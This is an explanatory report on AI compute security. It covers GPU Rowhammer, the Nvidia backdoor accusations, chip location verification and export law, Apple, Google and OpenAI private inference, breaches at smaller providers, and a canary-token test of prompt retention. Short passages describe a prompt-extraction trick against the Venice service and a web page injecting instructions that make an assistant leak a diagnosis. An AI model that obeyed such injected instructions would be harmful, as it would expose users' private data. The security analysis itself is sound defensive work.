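Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. This is consistent with the double-flip attack, but Lin and colleagues report that their triple-flip attack succeeded with the IOMMU on. The triple-flip attack relied on the driver flaws from GPUBreach, so fixing those flaws may stop it. Nvidia assigned no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, so administrators who track flaws by CVE are more likely to miss the problem.

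### Is data-centre memory vulnerable?

The H100, the B200 and similar chips use a different type of memory called HBM. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the HBM in a data-centre GPU. The GPUThor team tried their attack on an A30, a data-centre card with an older version, HBM2, and flipped no bits. They also failed on three data-centre cards without HBM, the A10, L4 and L40.

These failures are encouraging but weak evidence. The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each card, using methods developed for the workstation cards, and did not report testing an H100 or B200. They say the other cards may not be vulnerable, or may have different defences that only a more sophisticated attack could overcome. Ataberk Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips in a 2023 laboratory study, so HBM2 itself is not immune. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues add that Nvidia's notice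 suggests several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

Confidential computing should make these chips harder for an outsider to attack. In one mode that Nvidia describes for Hopper, each confidential virtual machine gets a whole GPU to itself, so an outsider cannot run a program on the same GPU as the victim. An attacker would first have to get code into the victim's virtual machine.

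HBM3 and GDDR7 memory also correct some errors inside the memory chip, before the data reaches the rest of the GPU. This protects the owner from occasional bit flips, but makes it harder for Lin and colleagues, or anyone else outside the memory maker, to tell how often bits are flipping.

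## Nvidia chips: suspected backdoors and proposals to verify location

In July 2025, China's internet regulator said it suspected that Nvidia's H20 chip had a backdoor, a hidden function that could let someone abroad track the chip or switch it off. Members of the US Congress worried instead that Nvidia's AI chips were too hard to track. In May, they had introduced a bill that would require exporters to check that the chips had not been smuggled to China.

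Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, giving it less computing power than the H100 to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit supporting documents.

The regulator published no suspicious code or test results. It pointed to the American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and to unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. At most, this suggested that Nvidia could build such functions, not that the H20 contained them. The regulator doesn't appear to have published any technical findings since. It may have had secret evidence, but it had another reason to discourage sales, because China wants its companies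 to buy Chinese chips.

Nvidia denied the accusation and soon adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," as quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. Nvidia also had sales to protect, so its denial was not much stronger evidence than the accusation. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). The trackers were in the shipments rather than the chips, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

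### What a buyer can check

A buyer who finds a backdoor has proved that it exists, but showing that a chip has none is much harder. The H100, which belongs to the same family as the H20, has 80 billion transistors. Taking a chip apart to photograph its circuits destroys it, and other chips in the same shipment could be different.

Much of a GPU's behaviour also depends on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that this firmware is closed-source and vendor-signed. A buyer can't read the source code or replace the firmware with their own. Nvidia could also add a function in a later update, which even a perfect earlier inspection would not have covered.

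Testing the chip's behaviour won't find a well-hidden function either. The chip could, for example, shut down only when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need around 10²² years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

The buyer's best defence is to isolate the chip from the internet. A GPU normally reaches the internet through its server, so the buyer can block or record the server's traffic without having to understand the chip. Blocking it would stop most remote control, including any kill switch that needs an outside signal, but it wouldn't stop a function triggered by a date or a particular piece of data.

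### How many chips smugglers have moved

The American worry about smuggling has much stronger public evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000, close to the lower end. The upper end depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

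C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and through middlemen in Southeast Asia. In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion that governments and the media had found "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. By Epoch AI's count, documented cases alone amount to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

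### Timing a reply from a chip

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip because satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Most proposals therefore time a message exchanged with the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set out the idea.

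A trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and uses the time the exchange took to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. Only the 1,500 km figure is a physical limit, since the lower one assumes that the message went by fibre, and a determined cheat could use a faster radio link for part of the route.

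Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least about 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out every Chinese location. Few chips could reply that quickly, because signing also takes time. If a chip needs 8 milliseconds to sign, the delay can show only that it is within about 1,200 km of the landmark, even when both are in the same building.

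A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. More landmarks would reduce false alarms.

### What a fast reply leaves out

The signature shows that the reply came from something holding the chip's key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, and that computer would answer every ping while the chip was used in China. Researchers extracted such a key from an Intel processor in the TEE.fail attack, but nobody has publicly done so with an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

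A much easier way around the check is to use the chips remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

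IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates where a chip is from who uses it and what they use it for. A ping gives information only about location. Monfared and colleagues tried to learn about use by sending GPUs timed puzzles, which a chip solves more slowly if it is busy with other work. Slow answers can reveal that a chip is busy, but they give little idea of whether it is training a weapons model or answering customers' emails.

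A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. Officials would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but they would need to send someone to find out whether it had been taken to Shenzhen, sent for repair or thrown away.

### Inspectors and company promises

An inspector who visits a data centre can read serial numbers and ask why a rack is empty, but BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that smugglers can fill the racks with non-working replica servers and send the real ones elsewhere. Inspectors can detect the replicas by switching on a random sample of servers. If 5% of the servers at a site are fake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake.

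Inspections only work if the owner has no time to prepare. The Chip Security Act, the bill that would require location checks, lists "periodic" inspections as one of several acceptable methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise inspections when it writes the rules.

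The weakest method listed in the bill is a company's own attestation, meaning a signed promise that all the chips are accounted for rather than a report signed by hardware. It makes most sense where an American cloud company owns the building and operates the machines, because the company knows where its chips are and has a large business to lose if it lies. A promise from a reseller in a country where smugglers are active adds little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

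CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University, compared methods of verifying chip location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections came out best, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections. The study recommends using pings routinely and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results. Pings are more cost-effective than inspections, and the advantage grows as companies install more chips.

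CSET is less enthusiastic than that ranking might suggest. It expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", whereas IAPS estimated in its 2024 paper that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million. That estimate now looks optimistic for a scheme that has to cover every exported AI chip and follow up on those that stop responding.

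CSET also wants one body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because otherwise a chip could go missing from the records when it changes owners. The study recommends that the landmark servers be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran them, since the smugglers it exposed might be its own customers.

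### What the Chip Security Act would require

The wording of the bill has changed several times. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in June for the annual defence bill. It gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to require one for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The department could accept inspections, company attestations, pings or another method it trusts, and could set different rules for different regions. It could waive the rules if they overburdened American companies and other conditions were met.

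BISI points out that Chinese companies may legally buy chips inside the United States, where Huizenga's text does not apply. The text covers chips when they are exported or transferred, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have already moved. It also could not have prevented the evasion described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips directly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

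The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March required the Commerce Department to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location a company cannot confirm. In the June text, the rule "may include" that duty, so the department could require companies to check their chips without requiring them to tell the government when a check fails. Keeping a central record of chips and their users is also optional, and neither version requires any results to be made public.

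The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill's March version would need ten more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, which isn't much for a worldwide system. The estimate leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because they already need licences and the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate.

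Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of export controls wanted to attach the Chip Security Act to this year's. On December 3, 2026, Scott gave the last approval needed to add it and two other chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long, on December 8. It includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Those requirements may differ in detail from Huizenga's June text.

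Other parts of the package might matter more than tracking. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the package would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences would address GPU rental, which a ping can't detect, although someone would still have to identify the real customer.

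### Nvidia's changing account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Foster recalled that when he raised technical safeguards, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

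Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations, but it is believable because other evidence supports it. Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the kind of data that location checks need, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and CSET thinks such a system is feasible. The association had a stronger case for the word "untested", because a company can build a feature long before anyone knows how well it resists smugglers with millions of dollars at stake.

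In December 2025 Nvidia also announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. When *MIT Technology Review* asked about this in October 2026, Nvidia replied with its "drop in the bucket" statement.

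Two months later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026). He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". An optional service can't do much against smuggling by itself, because a smuggler will not install it, but it could help an honest cloud company notice that some of its chips had moved.

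When Huang testified, the senators wanted to know about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling GPUs to China. Shepardson and Freifeld report that US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, Huang denies giving the executive confidential information, and Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

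His most important assurance was that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This claim is narrow because it would be true even if Nvidia had sold to a smuggler, as long as nobody at the company believed the customer was one. An internal email could prove it false, but only investigators are likely to see such emails. Scott demanded that the company preserve all relevant records.

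Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had earlier resigned, on November 12, and that the directors reinstated him 11 days later, saying that input from the US government had left them confident he posed no national security risk. Nvidia's customers, in China and elsewhere, have only the board's account of that input.

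### Does checking a chip make it weaker?

Nvidia objects to building controls into chips because an attacker could find and use them too. In August 2025 it compared such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in 1993 that let officials decrypt people's calls. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access by trying at most a few tens of thousands of values for a 16-bit checksum.

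The comparison supports Nvidia's case less than it seems to. Blaze's method let users escape surveillance while keeping their encryption. The equivalent flaw in a location check would let smugglers hide a chip, making the check useless, but it would not expose anyone's data. The Clipper chip was dangerous mainly because it contained a way to decrypt conversations, and a chip that responds to a ping doesn't need one. It receives a number and returns a signature, much as Nvidia's GPUs already do for attestation.

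Even a simple location-verification feature adds some risk. Its code might contain a mistake that lets an attacker into the firmware, and a central record of where every advanced chip is would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Publishing the code for outsiders to examine would reduce the first risk, and limiting what the record contains would reduce the second.

Verifying location by ping creates a problem for buyers who don't trust Nvidia or the US government. Their best protection is to isolate the chip, but a chip has to be reachable to answer a ping. These buyers could let only the landmark's messages through, or ask for inspections instead. A developer at RAND's SL5, with its isolated network, would face a similar conflict. A rule requiring pings would force some careful owners to choose between complying and protecting themselves.

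The objection is much stronger against remote shutdown. If an official can disable a smuggled chip, an attacker who steals the official's credentials may be able to disable thousands of legitimate ones. The Center for AI Safety's explainer says that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. It doesn't forbid Nvidia to build one or limit the department's other enforcement powers.

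Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever controlled the licences could stop a chip from working normally by refusing to renew its licence. The Chinese regulator said in 2025 that it feared something similar.

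## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other private AI services

Phones can't run the most capable AI models, so companies that offer them on phones have to send people's questions to a data centre. Apple, Google and OpenAI have each announced a service meant to answer those questions without letting anyone at the company read them. Apple announced its service, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, and gives outsiders more to check than the other two companies do.

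### Apple's five requirements

Apple encrypts iMessages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. *PCC* (2024), an assessment of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that Apple can't do the same for a question to a chatbot, because the model has to read the question to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the system that handles the question in readable form.

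Stateless computation means a server uses the question only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, even for debugging. Each time a server restarts, it throws away the random key that encrypted its storage, so nobody can read anything a program left there by mistake.

A guarantee is enforceable if the technology ensures that it holds even when staff don't follow it. Apple's example is the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. In an ordinary service, the load balancer may decrypt traffic, and an engineer looking for a fault could end up recording thousands of users' requests. Apple's load balancers never have the keys needed to decrypt the requests.

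Under the requirement of no privileged runtime access, administrators cannot log in to a live server, even during an outage. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and only logs and measurements it has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server. A stolen administrator password is therefore much less useful than in an ordinary service.

Non-targetability means that nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system. Apple is more ambitious here than Intel and AMD, which treat physical attacks such as TEE.fail as out of scope. It assumes that a sophisticated attacker may defeat a server's hardware protections, and tries to prevent the attacker from using that server to target a chosen victim. If there are 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its question so that only 20 of them can read it, a spy who controls one server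 can read at most 0.2% of the questions and can't choose whose they are. To make tampering harder, Apple also takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an observer from outside the company monitors further checks at the data centre.

Verifiable transparency requires that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software handles users' requests. Apple supports this with a transparency log, a public record of every software release. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot change existing ones without being detected.

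### How the log works

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Apple publishes a log of the hashes of all the code that runs on its servers. Logs of this kind usually combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. If someone deletes an old entry, the log's final hash no longer fits the earlier final hashes, and anyone who kept a copy of those can detect the change. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so a phone can check the proof quickly.

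A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a program does, so Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it or once an update is available, whichever comes first. A malicious release could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. The log is better at deterring Apple from cheating than at preventing it, because the release's fingerprint would stay there as evidence.

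Researchers can run a simulated server on a Mac. They can also read some of the source code, including the program that enforces the log check on a user's device and the one that filters what a server may record, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple pays people who report serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) announced that one of the security company's researchers had received $150,000 for finding a path traversal, a flaw that lets a file name direct a program outside its intended folder. The reward is good evidence that outsiders look for faults and that Apple's own reviewers had missed one.

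### What happens to one question

Suppose an iPhone user asks about a biopsy result, and the question needs a larger model than the phone can run. The phone has to show that it is allowed to use the service without identifying its owner, so it gets a single-use token through a blind signature.

In simplified form, the signing server has a public key made of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and a secret number *d*. Raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, as long as the arithmetic keeps only remainders after dividing by *N*. The phone picks a random token *m* and a random number *r* to disguise it, and sends *mrᵉ*. The server raises this to the power *d* and returns *mᵈr*. The phone divides by *r*, which leaves *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen. When the phone later presents the token, Apple can tell that the signature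 is genuine but not which phone asked for it.

The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't read the question. Apple's load balancer receives the name of the requested model but not the address, and it returns a small set of servers that are probably free. An attacker who wanted to use one person's address to steer their questions to a compromised server would have to take over both the relay and the load balancer.

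Each available server supplies an attestation report that lists the fingerprints of its code and identifies its public key. The phone checks that Apple certified the machine, then compares the fingerprints with the transparency log. It rejects any server that fails either check, and if none passes, the phone does not send the question.

Once the phone has approved some servers, it encrypts the question and then encrypts the key separately for each server. One of those servers decrypts the key, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes both the question and the answer.

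The user doesn't have to do anything, which partly meets O'Neill's demand for evidence that non-experts can use. But Apple wrote the phone software that performs the checks, and a future update could weaken them. That would be risky for Apple because researchers can examine the phone's software too, but the user still has to trust Apple as the maker of the phone.

### The move to Google's data centres

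For its first two years, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud to run the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, on models built with Google's Gemini technology. The new machines combine Intel processors, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

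The five requirements stayed the same but became harder to meet. Apple now depends on a type of TEE whose attestation keys researchers have already stolen, and the servers are in buildings that another company guards. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" and describes several additional defences.

One safeguard is a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. As with the transparency log, Apple can add to the ledger but can't secretly edit it. This should stop anyone from using a key stolen from another server, as in TEE.fail, to join the system.

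Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware whose signature all other checks depend on. An attacker who had stolen an Intel key would still need to get past a second company's chip.

The third defence covers the software outside the confidential virtual machine, including the server's operating system, which confidential computing normally treats as untrusted and ignores. Apple holds this software to the same rules as the rest, so its code must be open to inspection and administrators can't have special access. Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of it. Inside the protected area, a separate virtual machine that accepts no outside input holds the keys, so a flaw in the program that runs the model shouldn't expose them directly.

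These defences should work well against an outside criminal, but less well against Google, which owns the buildings, operates the machines in the ledger and makes the Titan chip. If Titan is one of the two roots of trust, Google would have to defeat only the other, so using two vendors would give less protection. Google has strong commercial reasons not to try, and Apple's method of spreading out requests would make it difficult to target a particular user, but a government could put pressure on Google.

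In June, Apple said the Google Cloud version of Private Cloud Compute would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, and it put off the updated security guide until later in the year. So people who used the preview had to trust Apple about which protections were already on.

### Google's version, vouched for by an auditor

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In the launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Google promised that no one else would be able to access a user's personal data, "not even Google". At that point, most of the outside evidence for this was a review by NCC Group, a security firm Google had hired.

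The main difference from Apple's system was that Google checked its own servers and the user's phone relied on the result. A phone using Private AI Compute carried a fixed public key, and Google's internal key service held the matching secret key. That service would decrypt a question only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation.

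Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), consultants at NCC Group, concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that Google's design protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. For example, Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server that copied every question. The consultants considered this power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the questions.

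The concern about the chips is justified, since any chipmaker could add a hidden way for data to leave, but the concern about the software is less convincing. Apple's phones were already checking servers against a public log, which makes it much harder for a company to swap in an altered program unnoticed. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs themselves, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but not what the change did.

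The consultants studied the system's overall design in April and May 2025, then some of its components from June to September. They did not review the phone apps or the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath the system. They reported 11 findings, rating three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational.

The most serious privacy flaw was a timing leak in the relay system. As in Apple's system, a phone first identifies itself to one server to get an anonymous token, then sends its question through an outside relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. Because these steps happen close together, someone who could see both servers' records would know whose question it was if only one phone had asked for a token just before it arrived. If 1,000 phones had asked in the same few seconds, the timing alone would only narrow the sender to those 1,000.

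Google called the timing risk theoretical, because the system has so many users that individual requests are hard to match. That is a good answer for someone who asks an ordinary question at a busy time, but a weaker one for someone with unusual habits. For example, Anderson and colleagues said Google could learn to recognise a person who regularly uploads large documents. They considered timing difficult to exploit but still thought it was the most prominent privacy risk, because a lone insider might exploit it with little chance of detection.

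The consultants also found flaws in how the system handled attestation. An attacker could exhaust a program's memory by flooding it with attestation data before the encrypted session began, which could stop the service but not expose anyone's questions. The code that verified Android phones' certificates was fragile. Another function reported success if it found no valid attestation to check. This situation should not arise in normal use, but the function's behavior could make a mistake elsewhere exploitable.

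Google said it was working on the findings. It also promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to pay researchers who found flaws in the service.

Anderson and colleagues were open about how much they had to take on trust from Google. They lacked permission to test directly whether a crashing program would save users' data, so Google staff crashed three programs and showed them the result over a shared screen. Google said that only those three programs handled raw user data, but the consultants could not confirm this. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other services only lightly. Most importantly, only Google and auditors to whom it had given access could check whether somebody had compromised the running system.

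### A memory in the cloud

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that by September 2026 Google had published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof public record of its server software. Phones will be able to verify the software before sending any data.

In the same month, however, Google announced a move away from stateless computation in Private AI Compute, which until then had kept no data after a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a lasting memory that lets an assistant continue a conversation on another device. Google will store the memory encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the assistant uses the memory, a protected server will decrypt it temporarily, add anything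 new and encrypt it again.

A thief who copied the stored files would get nothing readable. But memory makes the protected server's security more important, because someone who had compromised the server could learn far more from a single visit. With a stateless service they would get the question about the biopsy, but with memory they might also get months of earlier questions about symptoms, money and family.

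In November 2026, Google also introduced its first confidential TPU, the TPU 8tx, which relies on an AMD "Turin" processor for its protection, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

### OpenAI's test and the problem of abuse

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), it uses confidential computing, and outsiders should be able to verify the machines' security independently. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI hasn't announced a price or a general release date. It doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users, whose conversations OpenAI uses for training unless they opt out. These users arguably need the protection more, since OpenAI already excludes business customers'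 data from training by default.

A provider that can't read its customers' questions can't see whether a customer is planning a cyberattack. Software can examine each exchange without keeping it, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that some serious risks may become visible only across several exchanges. OpenAI's solution is a companion system called Private Safety Processing, which keeps the exchanges in encrypted storage that the customer controls and uses software to review them automatically. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

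This should work when a hospital wants to know if an employee is misusing the model. It is less reassuring when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the details then go to the culprit. OpenAI would still know that something serious had happened, and could ask questions or close the account.

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for businesses in September, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Customers' data stays in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and alerts go straight to them without review by Anthropic's staff.

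### Who reads the published code?

Smaller companies have been selling private AI services for longer than OpenAI has, and several of them publish their code. Their record is the best available test of whether outsiders catch problems, and it isn't very encouraging. Andrew Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reviews recent failures at three of them, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice.

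An experiment with planted secrets led to the discovery of a breached server at Phala. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection of its trusted execution environment. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems in Phala's live service.

NEAR AI's TEE was on, but the software inside it was vulnerable. The company runs models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control function for loading new weights. That function can run incoming data as code, so it should require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach a control function from outside and run malicious code.

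NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have observed requests on the server on November 8, including some in confidential mode. Attestation could not have warned those users, because the vulnerable software was what NEAR AI had approved and published.

An outside company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of the service's software releases since July and nearly caught the problem. It noted in August that the control functions had no password, and in September that only one program separated them from the internet. But it missed both flaws that the attacker combined.

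The flaw in Venice's service was a potential backdoor. Venice passes users' encrypted questions to other companies' protected machines, and each question comes with a key for encrypting the answer. That key travels outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites the part of the message that contains it. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke in, could substitute their own key and read the answers. KTibow, the researcher who reported this, says Venice or Phala could also add an instruction telling the model to repeat everything before it, which would reveal the rest of the conversation.

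Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. If each reviewer had an even chance of spotting it and worked independently, all four would miss it only about one time in 16. Either each reviewer had a lower chance of spotting the flaw, or they tended to miss the same things, which is plausible because they all looked at the same code.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit on which several of their services are built. He knows of no private inference provider in this group that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Apple is in a much stronger position because it has its own security staff, research tools and six-figure rewards. But even Apple's reviewers could miss a backdoor carefully disguised as an ordinary mistake.

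### Private answers can still be bad ones

The guarantees of all these services cover the user's data but not the model's behavior. Attestation can identify which model is running, but even the intended model may give a confident, wrong answer to a patient who asks about a biopsy.

The distinction matters more as assistants start to act for people. Apple lists tool use among the tasks it sends to Google Cloud. If the assistant books an appointment for the patient, the clinic has to receive some of the information that the TEE was protecting, and the clinic's computers may have none of these defences. A malicious web page could also trick the assistant into sending the diagnosis to a stranger, even if the server meets all five of Apple's requirements.

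Keeping no records also makes such mistakes harder to investigate. If a patient stops taking her medicine after consulting a model, an ordinary provider can look up the conversation, but a stateless service has deleted it, so the only record would be any copy on her phone.

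## Two million planted secrets: testing whether AI providers keep prompts private

Some services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, use hardware to enforce privacy, but most inference providers only promise it. One of the strongest promises is zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider doesn't store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. Customers can't inspect the provider's computers to check whether it keeps that promise.

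A team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested from outside whether AI providers keep prompts private. From July to November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the secrets. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results on November 19. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known hacking toolkit.

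### How a planted secret exposes a leak

The fake secrets were canary tokens, which nobody has an honest reason to use. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, lists keys to Amazon's cloud service, server passwords, unique web links, and references to private code repositories. The Amazon keys worked, but the accounts behind them were empty. Moore's team controlled whatever the secrets led to, so it could see every attempt to use one.

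Each secret went into only one prompt to one provider. If the team sends a key to a provider on Tuesday and somebody tries it a week later, they must have got it from Tuesday's request. They couldn't have guessed it, because the secret part of an Amazon key is 40 characters long. The keys could in theory have leaked from Dragos's own computers, but a thief there would probably have taken keys meant for many providers. In the largest theft, the stolen keys all came from requests to one provider during a few short periods.

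A planted password gives stronger evidence than a planted link. Anyone who tries the password has taken it from a prompt and wants to get in. A visit to the link may come from a program that automatically checks links for malware, and nobody may have read the rest of the prompt. A token identifies the request that leaked, but not always who leaked it. If the provider passed the request to another company, either could be responsible.

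The method misses any prompt that someone stores but never acts on. A thief looking for medical details would ignore an Amazon key, and a provider could break its ZDR promise for years by keeping logs that nobody opens. The test can therefore detect some privacy failures, but a clean result doesn't prove that a provider keeps prompts private.

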